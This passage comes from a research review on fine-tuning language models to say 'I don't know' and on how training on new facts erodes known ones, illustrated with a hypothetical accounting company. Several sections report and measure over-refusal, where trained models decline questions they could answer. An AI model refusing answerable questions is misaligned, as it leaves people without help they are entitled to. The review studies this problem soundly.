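| 7B | 93.6 / 93.3 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.7 / 66.4 |
| 13B | 94.4 / 94.0 | 77.3 / 64.1 | 68.9 / 51.9 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

R-Tuning scored higher in all six in-domain comparisons, but by less than a point in five. On held-out subjects it scored higher in four comparisons and lower in two, with large gains only for the 13B model. The 3B scores on MMLU are no better than random guessing, so they are not evidence for or against the method. Perhaps most useful for a company, ordinary fine-tuning left the 13B model with a score of 51.9, lower than the 7B model's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had damaged the larger model's calibration.

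The R-Tuning paper also trained on five datasets at once and tested on a sixth, HaluEval, where its method again performed better. The paper concludes from this that refusal is a "meta-skill" that a model can apply to any task, but one unseen dataset is weak evidence for such a general claim.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, cites a result that contradicts this claim. Feng and colleagues reported in an appendix that training of this kind struggled to generalise across domains and models. Feng also co-wrote the survey, which leaves the disagreement open.

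An and colleagues later ran a better test. They trained newer models on TriviaQA with the relabelling recipe and compared them with the same models that were only prompted to abstain when uncertain. Their reliability score combines how well a model answers the questions the base model got right with how well it abstains on the others. The score is low if either is poor.

| | TriviaQA (in-domain) | NQ | SciQ (science exams) | SimpleQA |
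|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, relabelled training | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, relabelled training | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |

Training helped a lot on TriviaQA. On the other datasets, it made less than two points of difference in five of six cases. The exception is Llama 3 on SciQ, where the prompt had produced hardly any useful abstentions. For these two models at least, Feng and colleagues seem to have been closer to the truth.

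The SimpleQA results also show how a habit of refusing can be mistaken for judgment about what a model knows. On that very hard set, the trained Llama 3 scored 96.1 for abstaining and 14.6 for answering. A model that didn't know 93% of the answers would score about 96 for abstaining if it abstained on every question.

### Why trained models abstain too often

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, use the term over-refusal for a model abstaining on questions it could have answered. They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with ordinary relabelling and tested it on TriviaQA and NQ.

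| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 67% |
| TriviaQA, after | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 77% |
| NQ, before | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 40% |
| NQ, after | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | 40% |

The error rate on NQ fell by more than half, but the remaining answers were no more reliable than before. The original model would have produced the same numbers if it had abstained on 57% of the NQ questions at random.

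That comparison is a little harsh on the relabelled model, because fine-tuning can also make a model's answers worse. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on unaltered TriviaQA answers, the share of all NQ questions it got right fell to 21.0%, and it got only 30% of the ones it attempted right. Compared with that model, the relabelled one is somewhat selective about which questions it answers. Llama 2 7B also improved, getting 37% of attempted NQ questions right after training, up from 29% before. Still, the customer sees only the final answers, and Llama 3's were as unreliable as before training.

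Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. The first, which they call static, arises when very similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose the base model can correctly answer where the Export command is but not where the Import command is. The two questions have almost identical representations inside the network, but the target for the Export question is "File" and the target for the Import question is "I don't know". The model can't easily separate them, so it learns to abstain on both.

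The other conflict is dynamic, because the labels describe the base model but the model changes during training. It becomes able to answer some questions that it got wrong at the start, yet their target is still "I don't know". To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 on questions it already answered well and tested it again. On MMLU, the probability of the correct letter rose at least slightly for 69% of the questions on which it had been below one half. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, their counts give only 12% to 23%, so outdated labels are probably a smaller problem for free-form answers.

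A simpler possible explanation is the share of abstentions in the training data, which also confounded Wee and Baghdadi's experiment. "I don't know" was the target for four out of five examples in every relabelled dataset that Zhu and colleagues used.

CRaFT, a method meant to reduce over-refusal, drops unknown questions that the model seems to be learning to answer. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most consistent and the unknown ones on which it is least consistent. In all eight comparisons with ordinary relabelling, CRaFT improved the overall score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones, but in seven of them it produced fewer right answers. On MMLU, Llama 3's right answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% and its wrong ones from 21.6% to 9.6%. That may well be a good trade, but it is odd that a method meant to reduce over-refusal led to fewer right answers.

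An and colleagues address the conflicting labels more directly. They train a simple classifier on the network's internal state to separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, then fine-tune on only the 25% of questions farthest from the dividing line, where lucky guesses and formatting failures are less likely to have made the labels wrong. Compared with ordinary relabelling, the version that uses the state just before the answer raised Llama 3's reliability score by about five points on each of the three unfamiliar datasets. For Qwen3 the gains were 2.9, 0.5 and 0.7 points, so cleaner labels help but don't make abstention carry over reliably to new domains.

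### Better judgment or more caution

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds a test from Minecraft's update history. It has 700 questions that were answerable from the game's wiki by the end of March 2025, and 300 about material added to the wiki later. Each model received five passages from the old version of the wiki and could also use its own knowledge.

One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide 0 points. The correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues don't count denials like this as abstentions, because a model can't rule out that the game has changed since its training.

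They tested three Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from the documents it is given. The 3B Trust-Align model correctly abstained on 89.3% of the 300 unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable ones. The base model attempted about 98% of those, judging by its accuracy figures. The wiki passages included the source of the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing documents explain only a small part of the drop in attempts.

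The tuned model was selective about when it abstained. To reach 89.3% by abstaining at random, the base model could have attempted only about 16% of the answerable questions. The tuned model also tended to attempt the easier ones. The published averages imply that the base model scored about 57% on the questions the tuned model attempted and 43% on those it declined. But the tuned model scored only 52% on the questions it attempted, so its answers were no better than the base model's, and its accuracy over all the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

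Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves models along the existing trade-off between attempting an answer and abstaining, without improving on it. They derived that trade-off from other models, many of them much larger, so it is a demanding standard for a 3B model. A fairer test would vary how readily the base model abstains and check whether the tuned model beats it at every level.

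The third model's results come closest to this. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3B model with supervised examples and then reinforcement learning to abstain and explain what information is missing. It reached 87.7% correct abstentions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. However, the training used a special prompt, and when Thakur and colleagues gave that prompt to the base model, it reached 75.7% correct abstentions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. The prompt alone accounts for 40 of the 52 points of improvement in correct abstentions. Training added the other 12 points and lowered attempts by about three points, which looks like a modest gain in judgment.

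The company might not want this kind of judgment, though. When a question has an answer, the reward that Liang and colleagues use gives 1 point for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Abstaining earns points only when the question itself is defective, as when a mathematics problem is missing a condition. The question about the idle session has an answer that the model doesn't know, so under this reward the model scores better by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

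### How fine-tuning can wear abstention away

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model abstain less. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests models on many kinds of questions that have no reliable answer, including ones with a false premise. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that fine-tuning can erode abstention, and Thakur and colleagues point to its finding that models abstained less after training for reasoning. Some of that loss may come from the reasoning itself rather than from changes to the weights. When Thakur and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in 13 models without retraining them, correct abstentions when given no documents fell by 14 points on average.

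A small part of the training data may be enough to cause such a shift. Luo and colleagues used a mathematical estimate of each example's influence to select 2.5% of a fine-tuning set, then rewrote only the answers in those examples. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, rewriting the answers as abstentions made the tuned models abstain more on questions with no known answer, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had much less effect. Deleting the influential examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects.

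One influential example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the training answer compared them anyway. The company could search its own data for similar cases, where a support worker pretended to know the answer. But this experiment mainly measured how often the model abstained on unanswerable questions, so the result is about the model's habit of refusing, not its judgment about when to refuse.

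### What carries over best

On this evidence, a confidence ranking carries over best. Training improved GPT-4.1-mini's ranking in all three new domains, and the TriviaQA selector's advantage over P(True) was larger on NQ than on TriviaQA. A habit of refusing also carries over, but the model can refuse without judging well which questions to refuse, as Llama 3 did on NQ. A numerical cut-off carries over worst, because it depends on how often the model is right in the new domain.

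The company should therefore choose its cut-off again for each kind of question that customers ask, using answers it has marked itself. The selector experiment used 500 questions to set its scale, which is a manageable amount of work. The manual contains many new facts, and neither the selector nor the GPT-4.1-mini training taught the model any, so the company can't assume that its model's ranking will still hold after training on the manual.

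## How training on new facts causes errors about known ones

Most of the accounting company's manual is new to its model. Training on new facts affects what the model answers when it lacks a fact, and it can also make the model get facts wrong that it previously got right, including facts unrelated to accounting.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

In the most influential experiment on this question, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 true facts, varying the share unknown to the base model from zero to 100%. Each model trained for 50 passes over its set, by which point it answered all the training questions correctly. The training facts couldn't help with the test questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

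The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions about the same relations peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. By then, the models had learned most of the known facts in their training sets but only a small part of the unknown ones. With further training, they learned the rest of the unknown facts, and their accuracy on other questions fell. Ending training at the peak is a standard technique called early stopping.

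Models trained on sets with more unknown facts did worse, however long they trained. But all the sets were the same size, so those with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, which alone could explain the difference. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained more models on the same sets with the unknown facts deleted. With early stopping, deleting them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained with unknown facts were clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training alone didn't cause the damage, since the models trained only on known facts lost very little from the extra passes.

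Early stopping prevents the harm by ending training before the model has learned most of the new facts. This is a problem for the company, which wants the model to learn the manual. If the company only wanted answers in a certain style, it could stop early without losing anything.

### What the regression predicts

To measure the effect, Gekhman and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy after every pass, along with how many known and unknown training facts it had learned by then. They fitted a linear formula to these results:

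accuracy = a + b × (known facts learned / all training facts) + c × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

| Test questions | a | b | c | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 training relations | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| The 7 held-out relations | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula accounts for, so the fit is close in both cases. Learning known facts raises accuracy, and learning unknown facts lowers it by about as much.

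Take a training set that is half known and half unknown:

| The model has learned | Training relations | Held-out relations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the known half | 36.9 + 0.5 × 7.3 = 40.6% | 36.2 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 37.8% |
| Everything | 36.9 + 0.5 × 7.3 − 0.5 × 8.3 = 36.4% | 36.2 + 0.5 × 3.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 36.3% |

On the training relations, learning the unknown half lowers accuracy by about four points, slightly more than learning the known half raises it. On the held-out relations, it lowers accuracy by one and a half points, which cancels nearly all of the benefit from the known half. The half-and-half model actually scored 43.0% on the training relations with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula's estimate is more than two points too low in both cases, but it predicts the size of the fall correctly. The constant *a* is the formula's estimate for a tuned model that has learned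 none of its training facts, not the base model's score. These figures therefore compare tuned models with each other and don't show whether tuning left the model worse than it started.

A regression can't establish that the new facts caused the fall in accuracy, since models also learn more new facts the longer they train. The comparison with models trained without the new facts is better evidence that they did. Kaplan and colleagues found the same thing in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy didn't fall.

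The largest drops that Gekhman and colleagues report are 14 points on the training relations and 6 on the held-out ones. The training relations covered facts such as where a place is, where someone was born and whom they married, while the held-out ones covered who founded, wrote, owned or performed something. Learning the locations of obscure places therefore made the model worse at naming company founders, which is hard to attribute to confusion between similar facts.

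Still, this OOD test contains only short factual questions, so the 6-point figure may not hold for long answers, reasoning or advice. The researchers also chose when to stop training using questions about the training relations, and a different stopping point might be better for other questions. They updated all the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether LoRA would have had the same effect.

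### Facts the model half knows

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether training only on facts the model knows perfectly works best. They compared training sets that were each drawn from a single SliCK category, plus one with the natural mix of all four. The last two columns give accuracy on test facts that the base model had always got right (HighlyKnown) and sometimes got right (MaybeKnown).

| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, 50 passes | MaybeKnown, 50 passes |
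|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

The row for unknown facts shows the largest drop in accuracy. With early stopping, the model trained on them still correctly answered 95.6% of the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. After 50 passes through the training data, it correctly answered 55.8%, or about 980 fewer questions.

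Surprisingly, MaybeKnown facts made the best training set. Most of their advantage over HighlyKnown facts came from MaybeKnown test questions. Training on facts the model retrieves only some of the time seems to help it retrieve similar ones, while facts it always gets right give it little to practise. The natural mix did just as well with early stopping, so a company that stops training early may not need to sort its data this finely.

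Even training on MaybeKnown facts can make a model less reliable on facts it already knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on MaybeKnown facts with LoRA, then sorted all their facts into knowledge categories again. For Qwen2, 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts moved up at least one category, although the model had not been trained on them. But 21% of the HighlyKnown facts moved down, as did 14% for Llama 3. Some of these drops are due to chance, because a fact in the top category can only stay there or fall when retested. Li and colleagues retested the untuned models to check, and concluded that training caused a significant part of the changes.

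### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling, as Kang and colleagues had. In the training set that was half known and half unknown facts, they changed the target answer for every unknown fact to "I don't know". The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Training targets | Questions answered | Right among answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
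|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answers, 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Relabelled, stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Relabelled, 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. After 50 passes, relabelling had reduced wrong answers by 40 points and right ones by 4, a trade-off most companies would accept. But the model abstained too often. It declined 44% of the questions, while only 33% concerned facts unknown to the base model, so at least one question in nine was declined even though the base model could sometimes answer it.

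This result covers only the relations the model trained on. The figures may not hold elsewhere, given how poorly abstention carried over from TriviaQA to other datasets.

### Obscure facts can do it too

Facts that are obscure but not entirely new can also be bad training material. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) compared training on popular facts with training on obscure ones. For their cleanest test, they used only questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They split these questions by the popularity of the subject, so one half included the occupations of better-known people like Vanessa Angel and the other those of lesser-known people like Edwin Wallock. Both halves had the same kinds of question and the same three answers.

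None of the test questions had the answer "actor", so a model that had only learned to give that reply would fail. The model trained on popular subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. Without any tuning or worked examples, the score was 20.1%, so even training on obscure facts helped, presumably by teaching the model what kind of answer to give.

The gap was small on the most popular fifth of the test questions and widened as the test included less popular ones. A company that wants good answers about obscure people may therefore do better to train its model on facts about famous ones. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that training on obscure facts leads a model to rely on shortcuts, such as naming a common occupation no matter who the question is about.

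The gap remained even when the best stopping point was chosen separately for each model and dataset. This is compatible with the PaLM result, because with sets of equal size the obscure facts could be less useful without doing harm. With early stopping, PaLM also scored three to six points lower when trained on the all-unknown set than when trained on the HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown sets.

The results on history questions from MMLU are harder to explain that way. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data it knew best, 55.6% after training on the other half, and 58.8% after training on all of it. The full set includes the better-known half, so adding the less familiar questions apparently lowered accuracy even with early stopping. The drop is only 2.6 points on a multiple-choice exam, so I would not call it a refutation, but it is a reason not to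 treat early stopping as complete protection.

Training on a random half of the short-answer data worked almost as well as training on the popular half. Including some well-known facts seems to offset much of the damage from obscure ones.

### Training on invented people

No one can be certain which facts a commercial model saw in pre-training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a very small model, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer.

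This set-up gives an exact standard for overconfidence. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. If a model has never read about a person, its best strategy is to give each city a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it puts 50% on one city and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 5.2, because the favored city is nearly always wrong. A loss above the no-knowledge level on unseen people therefore means that the model is predicting confidently without any basis.

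The model's loss on unseen people rose above that level at about the time it began to learn facts about individuals in its training data, which means it was making overconfident errors before any fine-tuning. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so its confidence could have helped a user tell the two apart.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones, and the collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training data (replay) reduced the final loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The collapse came from training on new people rather than from further training in itself. When they fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared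 only rarely in its original training, there was no such collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

In the PaLM experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used batches of 128 questions, so 5 to 10 passes come to roughly 240 to 480 updates. After that many, the small model had already lost much of what it knew, but PaLM still answered almost all HighlyKnown questions correctly, even when trained only on unknown facts. The small model may have forgotten sooner because of its size or because it had never learned anything except these biographies. In any case, early stopping can't help a model that loses its old facts before it learns new ones.

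### Which other questions suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also invented 3,000 people but used real language models. They first trained Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They set aside 1,000 of the 2,000 for testing and used facts about the other 1,000 as the known facts for fine-tuning. The unknown facts were about the remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies were not in the earlier training.

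In one study, the baseline model trained on known facts of four types: birth year, death year, university and major. Each of four other models trained on unknown facts of one type and known facts of the other three. All five were also tested on real questions from Wikidata.

| Type replaced with unknown facts | Accuracy on that type, baseline → variant | Accuracy on Wikidata questions, baseline → variant |
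|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | 19.9% → 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | 19.9% → 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% → 24.4% | 19.9% → 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | 19.9% → 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half. On the three types that still had known training facts, it fell by at most about three points. Accuracy on the Wikidata questions, which had no known training facts to protect against this, fell by two to six points.

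Dang and colleagues then replaced only some of the known facts of one type with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts, accuracy fell steeply even with few unknown ones. They conclude that a type made up entirely of unknown facts does more damage than a larger number of unknown facts spread among known ones.

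Part of the fall could also come from missing practice rather than damage, because a model that sees no known universities in fine-tuning doesn't practice retrieving the ones it has read about. The loss on the affected type was about as large after one pass (52% of the baseline's accuracy) as after 20 (49%), which fits missing practice better than the slow decline in PaLM does. Missing practice doesn't as easily explain the smaller losses on the other three types, whose training data didn't change. Either way, if the manual has a hundred questions about time limits, the company should add some questions about time limits whose answers the model already knows.

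A larger model did no better. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, training it for a single pass over the data. Relative to baseline, accuracy fell by 74% on the affected type, 3% on the other types and 10% on the Wikidata questions.

The study also covered 12 reasoning tasks, in which the model had to recall a fact and use it to work out an answer. One asked for the tenth anniversary of a person's death. Training on that task with unknown people reduced accuracy on it from 67.7% to 9.1% but hardly changed accuracy on the other reasoning tasks. Across all 12 such experiments, accuracy on the real factual questions from Wikidata barely fell, from 28.6% to an average of 27.9%.

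To find out what makes damage spread, Dang and colleagues rewrote the reasoning questions in several ways and measured how much accuracy fell on each version.

| Version of the question | Share of words in common | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
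| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

Shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning. If this holds for other data, training on "After how many minutes does the program lock an idle session?" could cause more errors on "After how many minutes is an egg hard-boiled?" than on a differently worded question about login security. A question would then be somewhat protected if its wording differed from the training data, but not if only its subject did.

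Changing the order of the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on unknown facts first and then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. It did nearly as well on questions about the invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and better than one trained on the same examples in random order. The ordered and random-order models saw the same number of known facts, so a shortage of known facts can't explain the difference between them.

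### Whether the lost answers are fabrications

All of these studies measure accuracy, which can also fall because a model abstains more or gives correct answers in a form that is marked wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues justify their measure by arguing that if one tuned model scores lower than another, the difference must come mostly from facts the base model knew. The training facts don't overlap with the test questions, so every tuned model gets nearly all the questions about unknown facts wrong. The researchers define a wrong answer about a known fact as a hallucination with respect to the model's existing knowledge, whether the fact is gone from the weights or the model just fails to produce it.

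The models in the experiment always answered unless they had been trained on "I don't know", so each right answer lost became a false one. The experiment therefore shows an increase in false answers, but it can't show a greater willingness to guess, because the guess rate was 100% throughout. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers without a basis in its knowledge. The losses on held-out relations fit that idea, but they would also fit a model that had become worse at retrieving facts.

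Testing whether a model guesses more readily after fine-tuning requires a model that can decline to answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 3,000 unknown facts. The tuned model became more confident and refused to answer in only a few cases. When certain answers were very common in the training data, it tended to give them to other questions too, which is much closer to what people usually mean by making things up. Mixing in known facts gave the best balance between facts gained and facts lost, but it slowed the learning. With ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the model learned only 48% of the new facts after ten passes, compared with 98% when trained on the new facts alone.

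The problem of correct answers being marked wrong is more serious for ordinary domain fine-tuning. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, training it to answer with an option and an explanation. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They then examined 300 questions where the model's answer was marked correct before tuning and wrong afterwards. In 77% of these cases, the problem was the answer's length or format. Some of the others were real errors that named the wrong person or place. Putting four worked examples before each question recovered 90% of the 300 answers, so the model had not lost most of these facts.

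This objection is much weaker against the PaLM experiment, in which the training and test answers had the same short form and every model had been trained to produce it. It applies directly to the accounting company, which would train its model on explanations from a manual and then test it on general questions. Before the company concludes that its model has forgotten the capital of France, it should give the model a few worked examples and read the answers marked wrong.

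## Why new facts disturb stored ones, and how training can limit it

Gekhman and colleagues found that a model that learns where obscure places are gets worse at naming company founders. Knowing why this happens might help the accounting company teach its model the manual without this loss. Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible causes, then looked for ways to prevent the damage. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model previously got it right, so their results concern facts the model once knew.

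### Three possible causes

One possible explanation is that the model has learned by imitation to answer whether or not it has the answer. If so, training on any set of unknown facts should do about the same damage, whatever their topic.

Another possible explanation is that the model has limited capacity. If new facts push old ones out, the damage should be spread over everything the model knows and grow with the number of new facts.

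The last possible explanation is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update for one name may also change the answers for others like it. If so, the damage should mostly affect facts about similar things.

To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of a large set of made-up places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question format and training settings were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in every case.

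Accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but at most 4 points with a million random identifiers. Limited capacity can't easily explain the difference, because the model had to store the same number of facts both times. Simple imitation can't easily explain it either, because both versions trained the model to answer a million questions it had no basis for answering.

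The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of identifiers. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the damage followed the similarity between the new names and real cities:

| New names | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
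| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the average cosine between the base model's internal representations. Because it can be computed before fine-tuning, a developer could in principle estimate in advance which new facts will do the most harm. The names mattered much more than the answers. When the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels, training on a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, compared with about 4 for a million identifiers.

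A manual won't contain a million facts, so the 10-point loss is more relevant to the company, though even that loss required 10,000 facts.

### Facts in an associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with a simple associative memory, which stores pairs of items by adding them all into one matrix:

W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ, summed over all stored subjects x

Here k_x is the "key", the vector that represents a subject such as Milan, and u_f(x) is the vector for its answer, Italy. To look up a subject, the memory gives every possible answer y a score,

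s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and returns the answer with the highest one. If all the keys were at right angles, looking up Milan would retrieve only what was stored under Milan. Similar names have overlapping keys, so part of what is stored under one leaks into the others.

Now suppose that training adds a new subject j with the answer a. One training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

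change = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The angle brackets are dot products, η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The old subject appears only in the last factor, the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points above Greece as the country Milan is in. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 0.5 for Bergadena. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the same step raises it by 0.35 for Milan, and after six such steps the model puts Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead named by an identifier whose overlap with Milan is 0.05, each step raises Greece's relative score for Milan by only 0.025, and the model takes more than 80 steps to make the same error.

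Real training sets contain many new places in many countries, so most of these pushes cancel out. The probability that the model forgets an old fact is then roughly

P(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d))), where S = Σ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩² over all new facts j

The margin m is the right answer's lead (2 points for Milan), d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. Ten thousand new facts with an overlap of 0.7 give S = 4,900. An overlap of 0.05 would require nearly two million facts to reach the same S.

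The formula also implies that facts with a small margin are lost first. This fits another result, that accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the base model always got right but by about 21 points on facts it got right only some of the time.

The measured similarities fit the formula less well. If the overlap between identifiers and real cities averages 0.45, a million identifiers give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, since no overlap exceeds 1. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more damage than the name-like places, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative and use the similarities only to rank the four kinds of name. The mismatch may arise because much of the 0.45 comes from something all the keys share. Pushes through that common part would cancel out when the new answers are spread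 evenly over many countries, as they were here.

### How the damage reaches other kinds of questions

In the main experiments, Kaplan and colleagues drew their held-out facts from the same four relations as the training facts, so their results don't show why learning about places should affect answers about company founders. Overlap between similar names doesn't seem to explain it either.

The common part of the keys might explain why new facts disturb stored ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's hometowns, employers and other attributes came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes all came from B's lists. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model was never trained on group A again, and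 finally declined slowly.

Since the new answers all came from B's lists, every update pushed the model towards those lists. All the questions shared some structure, so the updates also moved the representations of the old facts in that direction, and answers from B's lists came to score higher than the right answers for group A. When the researchers subtracted this common shift from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which showed that most of the lost facts were still stored in the model.

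Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a real language model with 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people or real products, and tested it on a varied set of old facts. Both kinds of training lowered recall of the old facts, which later recovered only in the training on invented people. They think this is because a product's name is a clue to its maker, so the common shift keeps helping the model and training never reverses it. After training, they removed a single direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts, so the method is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

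A common shift could explain the lost facts about founders, although nobody has looked for one in PaLM. If it does, the answers used in training matter, which seems to contradict the finding that replacing the countries made little difference. The results may differ because Kaplan and colleagues mixed known facts into their training data, which would counteract any shift towards the new answers, while Palit and colleagues used only new facts.

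Dang and colleagues found that damage spreads through shared wording and traced this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw information from earlier words. After training on unknown facts, their models gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer. They would then have had to rely more on the rest of the question, which similarly worded questions share. Penalising changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the errors considerably, including on the Wikidata questions. But on those questions, attention to names fell even further under the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

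The damage seems to have limits. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either known or unknown facts and compared the two versions on questions increasingly different from the training data. With early stopping, the version trained on known facts was ahead by 12 points on the same kinds of questions, 9 on other questions from the same collection, 4 on another set of short factual questions, and 1 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. MMLU differs from the training data in subject and format, so we can't tell which difference explains the small gap there.

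### What is left of the imitation argument

The experiment with identifiers is good evidence that imitation isn't the main reason models lose stored facts. But the imitation argument was mostly about questions whose answers the model lacks, and Kaplan and colleagues exclude those questions from their measure.

Identifiers also don't look like anything people normally ask about, so a model might learn to guess when a question contains one without guessing more often about ordinary places. The experiment therefore narrows the imitation argument but doesn't refute it. Interference can explain why the company's model forgets where Milan is, while imitation may still explain why it answers "After 15 minutes" when the manual gives no time.

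### Training only part of the network

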